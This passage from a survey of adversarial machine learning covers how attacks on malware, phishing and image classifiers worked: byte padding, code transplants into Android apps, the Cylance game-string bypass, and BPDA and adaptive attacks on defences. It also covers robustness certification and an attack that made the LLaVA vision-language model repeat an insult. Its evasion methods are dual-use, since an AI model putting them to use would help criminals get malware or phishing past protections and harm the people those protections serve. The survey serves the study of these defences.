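Anderson and colleagues also tested ten of the altered files and found that only eight still ran properly, even though every change was supposed to be safe. Some malware breaks the rules of the file format on purpose, and the editing software couldn't always handle it correctly. Ten files is a tiny sample, but if the same share failed throughout, the 24% evasion rate would mean that about 19% of the files both evaded detection and still worked.

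An attacker can avoid this problem by running every version to check that it still works. Xu and colleagues did this with malicious PDF documents, using a sandbox to discard versions that were no longer harmful. Anderson and colleagues report that Xu's team found nearly 17,000 evasive versions of 500 documents and fooled both target classifiers on all 500, though the checking took a lot of computation.

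Later systems did much better against Windows classifiers. *MERLIN* (2022) reports evasion rates of 100% on MalConv and 67% on EMBER with one learning method, and 74.2% on EMBER with another. Against an unnamed commercial antivirus program, the two methods reached 30% and 70%. *MAB-Malware* (2020) removes every change the attack didn't need, so the remaining changes show what the classifier relied on. Some of its attacks also transferred between similar commercial products.

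### Android apps with transplanted code

Early attacks on Android classifiers often changed only the list of features the classifier reads, not the app itself. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack by Grosse and colleagues on neural networks that used 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attack succeeded 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the network, but it never produced an app.

Pierazzi and colleagues produced actual apps, mainly to fool DREBIN, a linear classifier that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. They assumed the attacker knows everything about DREBIN. For each component that DREBIN associates with harmless apps, they cut a working piece of code out of a real app, along with everything it depends on, and inserted it into the malware behind a condition that is never true, so the code never runs. A tool that only reads the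 app can't easily detect this.

These pieces of code come from harmless apps but may also contain features that raise the score. The attack therefore measured each piece's features beforehand, discarded any piece that raised the score overall, and added the most helpful pieces first.

They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Of 5,952 malicious apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 (89.5%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69.0%). The attack fooled both classifiers with every app it managed to build. In most cases, inserting the code took less than 100 seconds.

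The 100% figure excludes apps on which the code-editing software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran the altered apps in an emulator, but this couldn't test everything an app does. Even so, the result is strong evidence against measuring robustness by the number of changed features. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but one transplant can supply many at once, and the finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those that fooled DREBIN. Hardening the classifier reduced its detections by a fifth while adding almost no difficulty for the attacker.

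To fool a detector that watches what a program does, the attacker has to change that behaviour while keeping the program harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues inserted extra system calls that do nothing useful, and Anderson and colleagues report that this fooled the behavioural classifier every time. Pierazzi and colleagues object that the altered programs contained traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. *Tarallo* (2025) also attacks behavioural detectors by changing the program itself rather than only its recorded features.

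### The Cylance case

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, showed that a commercial antivirus program had the kind of weakness these studies describe. The program came from Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, and used machine learning to score files. They studied its engine and model and found a bias towards a popular video game. When they added strings of text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the file's score changed so much that the program usually let it through.

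According to the researchers' results, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers took about a week to do the analysis, develop the bypass and write the blog post. SC Media traces the bias that let the malware through to Cylance's developers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the model kept flagging them by mistake.

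Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass". According to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, compared with the roughly 85% that others reported. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant in practice because, at either rate, an attacker would need little effort and wouldn't have to rewrite the malware.

The researchers published without warning the company first. They told SearchSecurity that they didn't consider the bias a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised them for skipping the usual disclosure process. A learned bias is hard to fit into that process because there may be no faulty line of code to correct, but this one exposed customers in the same way as any other flaw.

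### Detectors built to withstand added content

Most of these attacks add harmless content, so one defence is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. The toy detector would have to stop subtracting points for the print dialog and the help page, so adding them would no longer help the attacker. But a harmless accounting program that uses the network would also lose those deductions, so the detector would raise more false alarms.

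Incer and colleagues tested this approach on Windows malware. Pierazzi and colleagues list its drawbacks as many false positives, an average fall of 13% in the detection rate, and a lot of manual work to choose features that are hard for an attacker to change. They also suggest that an attacker could get around it by inserting a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to a malicious one. The app's score would start low and might not rise far enough for the classifier to flag it.

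Anderson and colleagues tried adversarial training by adding 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the training data. The evasion rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. However, they attacked the retrained classifier with the same learned strategy as before, so an attacker who adapted to it might have done better. The editing software had also left unusual section names in the files, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that software. If so, it would miss malware edited with different software and flag harmless files edited with the same software.

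A certified detector has a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter its answer. For a file, a natural measure of size is edit distance, the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. *RS-Del* (2023) gets this proof by having the detector classify many copies of a file, each with random bytes deleted, and take the majority answer. If each byte is deleted with probability p, this removes all r of the attacker's edits with probability pʳ, leaving a copy that could equally have come from the original file. The attacker can therefore change the answer on at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the copies.

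Suppose the detector deletes 99% of the bytes and classifies 90% of the copies as malware. Fifty edits can change the answer on at most 39.5% of copies, so at least 50.5% are still classified as malware, and the majority verdict doesn't change. The guarantee doesn't cover 51 edits. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes would extend it to 510 edits, but each copy would then contain only a thousandth of the file. Such a guarantee could rule out an attack that changes a few dozen header bytes. But the query attacks on the EMBER trees added hundreds of thousands of bytes, and the detector has no proven protection against an attacker who can make the file as large as they like.

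### Newer data and layered products

Much of this research relies on old files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement dataset of 3.2 million files, including Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It also expands the Windows features to 2,568 numbers, which now cover digital signatures and warnings about files that break the format's rules.

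A decision-tree classifier trained on the first year of files caught 94.48% of the malware in the last 12 weeks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. That false alarm rate is too high for most uses. A network that checks a million harmless files a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily, and Joyce and colleagues note that many tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

They also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's scanners detected at first. Most of these files are apparently not adversarial examples computed against a known classifier, but they did evade real products. The classifier's precision-recall score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.572 on the challenge set. Part of that fall comes from the smaller share of malware in the challenge test, which has about 48 harmless files for each malicious one,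 so guessing would score 0.02. Half of the ordinary test set is malware, so guessing there would score 0.5. The detector still does far better than chance on the challenge set, but it would miss many of the malicious files at any threshold that kept false alarms rare.

The labels can also be wrong, because Joyce and colleagues counted a file as harmless if no scanner flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that every scanner still missed at that point would be labeled harmless, and a classifier trained on the dataset would learn to let similar files through.

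Contests to attack or defend malware detectors have also used EMBER. Joyce and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2021 Machine Learning Evasion Competition and say much of the work from such contests is unpublished, which makes it hard to compare with the academic attacks.

Language models that write code could give attackers more ways to change a program. Padding a program with unused data leaves its instructions in place, while a model could rewrite the instructions to do the same job differently. This would affect features that padding can't change. Unlike padding, though, rewriting could break the program, so the attacker would have to test each version. An evasion rate for rewritten malware means little unless it counts only programs that still run and still do harm.

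Commercial products also combine several layers of protection, and most of these tests cover only one. Anderson and colleagues warn that VirusTotal doesn't represent a vendor's full protection. An installed product may also monitor what the program does.

Suppose a behavioural layer stops 80% of the malware that the static scanner misses. For the product whose static detection fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, overall detection would fall from 98.7% to 86.1%, and the share of malware that gets through would rise more than tenfold, from 1.3% to 13.9%. The behavioural layer would also have to handle over ten times as many malicious files, each of which must start running before the layer can catch it.

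## Which defences have held up?

Most published defences against adversarial examples have failed once someone attacked them properly. A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one. Experiments can't show this, since they give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Even strong attacks miss weaknesses that others find. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack, which changes only a few pixels, with the standard set of such attacks. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded on 455 points where the standard set failed, and failed on 263 where the standard set succeeded. Running only one of them would have overstated the classifiers' robustness.

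### Defences that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences presented at a major machine-learning conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Some of these defences clean up the image before classifying it, using a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attacker can run the full defence to get the classifier's output, then compute the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing. This works because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

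For example, a defender could protect the three-pixel classifier by rounding each brightness to the nearest multiple of 5. The strip (100, 130, 100) stays the same and still scores 30 for "bar". Very small changes to it have no effect, so the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, gets the old value of (−½, 1, −½), and tries (103, 127, 103). The defence rounds this to (105, 125, 105), which scores 20, so the classifier outputs "blank". Without the rounding, the same change would have lowered the score only to 24.

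Other defences change the image randomly, so the gradient differs each time. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as researchers did to make the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from many angles. Defences that run a long series of calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode, but the attacker can often get around this by using a simpler approximation.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
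|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing patches of the image, and similar cleaning | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. When its designers combined it with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. They blame the weak attack used in training, which hadn't prepared the network for a stronger one.

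In the original results, perturbations computed on another model lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with more information should never do worse. The white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs of a hidden gradient, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or random guesses finding adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

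### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

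One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the area around it. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the defence.

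Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they weren't a random sample. They say they didn't exclude any because of the results. Their attacks used only known techniques, and the original evaluations had failed mainly because nobody had adapted those techniques to the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic test can replace adapting attacks to each defence.

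### A standard test and its limits

Automatic tests can still catch many weak defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. AutoAttack counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't.

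One of the PGD versions also uses a new loss. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores and the classifier is currently right, the loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

With scores of 30, 25 and 10, this is −5/20, or −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −500/2,000, which is also −0.25. Inflating a classifier's scores, as defensive distillation did, therefore can't hide its gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

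The RobustBench leaderboard, introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. It excludes some kinds of model to rule out defences that only make gradients useless, and it also accepts results from better attacks. In a ranking from late 2020, an ordinary network had 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack, close to the 45.8% they had measured with PGD three years earlier.

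In the same ranking, k-winners-take-all has a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues found 0.16%, but for a different network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap still suggests that AutoAttack can show that a defence is weak and yet make it look partly effective.

A more recent defence, MeanSparse (2024), removes small variations in a trained network's features. Adding it to the best CIFAR-10 network available raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench as of April 2026, a version of AutoAttack's PGD that used BPDA then lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse's robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, while the original network has 42.66%.

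### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up best, although it leaves many images vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues tested the version by Mądry and colleagues along with the other defences and couldn't disprove its claims. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner part finds the permitted change to each training image that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on these altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with a few steps of PGD.

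The three-pixel classifier answers "bar" if the middle pixel is brighter than the average of its neighbours by more than a threshold. If this difference is at least 30 for every bar in the training data and at most 10 for every blank strip, any threshold from 10 up to just below 30 classifies the training data perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel by 4 levels can change the difference by 8, which can lower a bar's difference from 30 to 22 and raise a blank strip's from 10 to 18. Adversarial training therefore has to set the threshold between 18 and 22. If the attacker can change each pixel by 6 levels, no threshold classifies every altered strip correctly, because a bar's difference can fall to 18 and a blank strip's can rise to 22.

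Training against ten steps of PGD multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Using a single step takes less computation, but the network may learn to resist only that weak attack. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-100 with a noisy one-step method had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 32/255. Adding a method designed to prevent this collapse raised robust accuracy to 3.46%, and ten-step training reached 4.13%. None of the three offered much protection at that budget. With ten-step training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

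Training for longer can also reduce robustness, an effect called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the hundredth pass through the data, when the training procedure first reduced the size of its weight updates. Robust accuracy then fell as training continued. More training images should help, and recent work often uses an image generator to make them.

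The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but not how accurate a similar classifier would be without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 classifiers on RobustBench. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust classifiers lose on average compared with ordinary networks.

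| Test | Robust classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, same or similar network | Loss, same network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

(Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its own tables, which are the source of these numbers.)

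More than half of the comparisons use a similar network because Bunzel couldn't find a published result for the same one. The ordinary networks also come from different projects with different training methods, so the losses aren't due only to adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR classifiers used extra training data, which could hide part of the losses.

The averages include many older classifiers, and the best ones lose less accuracy. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, though a later attack reduced the second figure to 73.10%. The network without MeanSparse, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained, now leads RobustBench with 93.68% clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%, so the RobustBench leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images.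 An owner would have to weigh those extra mistakes against how often anyone attacks the system.

### Would larger networks solve the problem?

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% with the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, which is still first. To estimate how much further it could go, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula of the form

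loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, because better images made additional data more useful.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The researchers estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match people, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. The estimate could be badly wrong, because it extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion from their best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, training would take three years on all those processors, for a classifier of pictures only 32 pixels wide. Making current networks larger is therefore an impractical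 way to close the gap, though a better training method could change that.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images. On the rest, the original label had become a poor fit, for example because a horse no longer looked like a horse. Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that perturbations from robust networks can change what people see. So 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255 on these small pictures, because a classifier that always gave the original label would sometimes disagree with people.

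### Proving that no small change works

Like the certified malware detector, randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. It changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whereas the malware detector deletes bytes.

Suppose the most likely class, A, has probability p_A and the runner-up, B, has probability p_B. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, the centre of the noise moves by the same distance. Each noisy image then becomes more or less likely, depending only on how far it lies in the direction of the move.

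In the worst case for the defender, the noisy images that the network labels A are the ones that lose the most probability. These are all the images behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The probability of A then falls from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise at most to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ). Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second, which is true whenever

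r < (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change with a smaller L2 norm can alter the answer, whatever the attacker knows about the network.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the image harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.8 and raised p_B to 0.2, the radius would fall to 0.84. Even σ = 0.5 is a lot of noise, equal to about 128 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

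A real system also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as A, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only about 1.9. The guarantee can fail if the sample was misleading, and each additional copy requires another run of the network.

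A certified radius shows that small changes won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is correct. It also guarantees little for large images under an L∞ budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5 levels per value. A 224 by 224 colour image has so many more values that changing each by one level gives an L2 norm of 1.52, which is outside that radius. Small rotations or changes of colour can also be far outside it.

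Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that defences with proofs of robustness couldn't yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large. However, a new attack can lower a measured accuracy but not a certified one.

### Detecting altered images

A system could also reject suspicious images instead of classifying them. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked adds noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

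Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual images. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change leave the image abnormally close to the decision boundary. The researchers instead altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these images, and none when the attack also averaged over the random noise.

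Tramèr argued in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. If a detector accepts and correctly classifies every unaltered image, and rejects any image altered by up to ε that it would otherwise get wrong, it could in principle be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given an altered image, the new classifier would search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, then return that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

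The search would take too long to be practical, so reliable detectors could still be easier to build than robust classifiers. But a claim to detect nearly all attacks at 8/255 deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify nearly all images correctly at 4/255.

A recent detector still misses most attacks that take it into account. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) add a second network to check the first one's answer. The system rejects an image if the second network gives that answer too low a probability. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejects about 5% of unaltered images. The table shows how often attacks that fooled the first network also got past the detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

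| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| New detector, L2 budget of 3 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Four older detectors, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 98–100% | 97–99% | 99.7–100% |

The new detector is clearly better than the older ones against L∞ attacks, but an attacker still succeeds more than half the time. The L2 budget of 3 is large for CIFAR-10, where an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. STL-10's original images are larger, so if Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept them at full size, the L2 budget is tighter than the L∞ budget. That may explain why the detector did better on STL-10.

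Most of the improvement came from a form of adversarial training. When the researchers trained the second network without attacks designed to fool it, 99.8% of attacks got past it on CIFAR-10. The activation patterns used to guide training made it more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but worse at detecting attacks. The second network correctly classified only 85.7% of clean images, compared with 93.4% for the first, so it seems to lose about as much accuracy on clean images as a robust classifier does.

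### Spending more computation on each answer

Another possible defence is to let models that reason before answering think for longer. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that this helped language models resist many text attacks but was much less effective against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites the Zaremba group's result for o1-v, an early OpenAI reasoning model that could interpret pictures. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, even though the attackers had computed the perturbations on other models.

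McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One had little or no adversarial training, one had a moderate amount, and one had a lot. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and a white-box attack altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. In some runs, they told the model to ignore any text in the picture.

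The attacker's loss is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence. After 300 steps, the loss for the most robust version was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The instruction made almost no difference for the middle version. The version without adversarial training repeated the insult despite the instruction. In a different test, the attacker tried to make a model call a football a "cube", and could fool the most robust version only by making the ball actually look like a cube.

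They found a similar pattern with a larger reasoning model. Longer reasoning did little for its robustness until they retrained the part that processes images on adversarial examples. After that, longer reasoning helped significantly. So a company can't rely on longer reasoning to replace adversarial training, at least for images.

The LLaVA experiment is weaker evidence than an AutoAttack score. It measured the attacker's loss instead of how often the attack succeeded, and averaged only two runs per condition. The attack also used a fixed step size, which Croce and Hein had identified as a reason PGD can overstate robustness. A stronger attack might show that the instruction protects the robust model less than it appears to.

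Evaluating such a model is harder than evaluating an image classifier. With ten classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label is wrong, and a program can check this. A model that writes sentences can give a misleading answer without repeating the attacker's words, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. If the model reasons at length, each attempt takes more computation, and an attack can fail just because the evaluator stopped too soon.

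## Do real attackers use these methods?

Most of the attacks described so far come from researchers. A criminal wants to get a message, page or file through with the least effort, and has no reason to compute a perturbation if blurring a logo is enough. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that it is unclear how the usual threat model of small changes to test images applies to deployed systems.

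Criminals certainly change inputs to get past classifiers, as spammers were doing 20 years ago. It is much harder to establish whether they also compute the changes, using gradients or long series of queries.

### Pages that confused a commercial phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), is the best-known paper to question whether real attackers use these methods. Two of the team, Anderson and Pierazzi, had built attacks on malware classifiers. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

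They then got data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing samples and passed them to experts to check manually. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) cites over 9,000 "evasions" in one month, which seems to be the same number. But this number counts pages the detector was unsure about, not pages that fooled it outright. Nobody can calculate an evasion rate from it without knowing how many phishing pages the detector scanned in total.

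The vast majority of the 9,000 were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked closely at a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The case is also in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* is a copy of that entry and lists the tricks.

| Trick | Count |
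|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they cover the same 100 pages, some pages combined more than one trick. Apruzzese and colleagues note that these techniques have been known for decades. Some phishers may not have been trying to fool an image classifier, since copying a logo from a poor screenshot produces a blurry logo.

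The data show that simple changes can be enough. They are weaker evidence that nobody uses complicated ones, partly because of how the pages were selected. Draganovic and colleagues describe a detector that compares each page with the websites of known brands and gives a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It blocks pages with high scores, allows those with low scores, and sends those in between to an analyst. A page that fooled such a detector completely would get a low score and never reach the analyst.

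The researchers also examined the pages by eye, so they could have missed the smallest changes that fool an undefended classifier, which are invisible. The sample was small too. If 3% of the pages in that group had contained a computed perturbation, a random sample of 100 would still have included none about 5% of the time. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

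### Why guessing can be cheaper

An attacker who estimates gradients from queries needs to see the classifier's answers, and many systems reveal very little about them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict depends on several layers and doesn't come back immediately. A spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or whether machine learning was involved.

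Attackers who can query a classifier freely may still do better by relying on what they already know. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which participants had to change the code of phishing pages so that a classifier would accept them, while keeping the pages' appearance in a browser the same. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm.

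Researchers usually compare black-box attacks by the number of queries they need, which would favour the winning team's attack. A criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the other. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted human effort. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them, rather than computing the adversarial example.

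If attackers mostly rely on simple tricks, a company may benefit more from adding other layers of defence than from making its classifier robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current defences are costly and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices could avoid the risk. Extra layers only help if they don't share the classifier's weakness, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Google's reverse image search had the same weakness.

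### How well do cheap attacks work?

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) ranks attacks on phishing detectors by where the attacker has to make the change. Suppose a detector uses the length of a page's web address as a feature, and the address has 40 characters. The phisher can easily move the page to an address with 20. Someone who can tamper with the detector's preprocessing could make it record 20 without changing the address. An attacker with access to the model's input could enter a length of zero, which no real address has. The last two attacks are much harder because the attacker first has to break into the detector.

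The study tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of three learning methods, three feature sets and two datasets. In the low-effort attacks, the phisher knew some of the features the detector used but couldn't query it to test changes to the page. The table shows the share of phishing pages that classifiers using all the features detected when the low-effort attack changed both the web address and the page's code.

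| Learning method | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | fell from 86% to 36% | also failed |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | fell from nearly 95% to about 80% | no significant change (p = 0.22) |
| Convolutional network | fell from nearly 95% to about 80% | small but significant fall (p = 0.002) |

The paper's abstract puts the damage at 3–10%, which understates some of these results. When detection falls from 95% to 80%, four times as many phishing pages get through. Logistic regression, the method Liang and colleagues found in Chrome's phishing filter, did worst.

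*SpacePhish* also calls some detectors "immune" to the low-effort attacks, based on the p-value of 0.22. The test didn't find a difference, but a small drop in detection is still possible. Some low-effort attacks made phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original pages in the first dataset and about 84% of the altered ones, because the phisher's blind changes had made the addresses look more suspicious.

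A follow-up by Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), *Multi-SpacePhish*, combined changes to the page with changes inside the detector, and detection fell from 95% to zero in the worst case. Few phishers have access to the inside of a detector, but the follow-up also reports that some changes that take little effort can have devastating effects.

### What the records of real attacks contain

MITRE ATLAS includes both exercises by researchers and incidents involving real attackers. Some of the best-known evasions of commercial security products, including Proof Pudding and the Cylance bypass, were demonstrations by researchers, so they show only what a criminal could have done.

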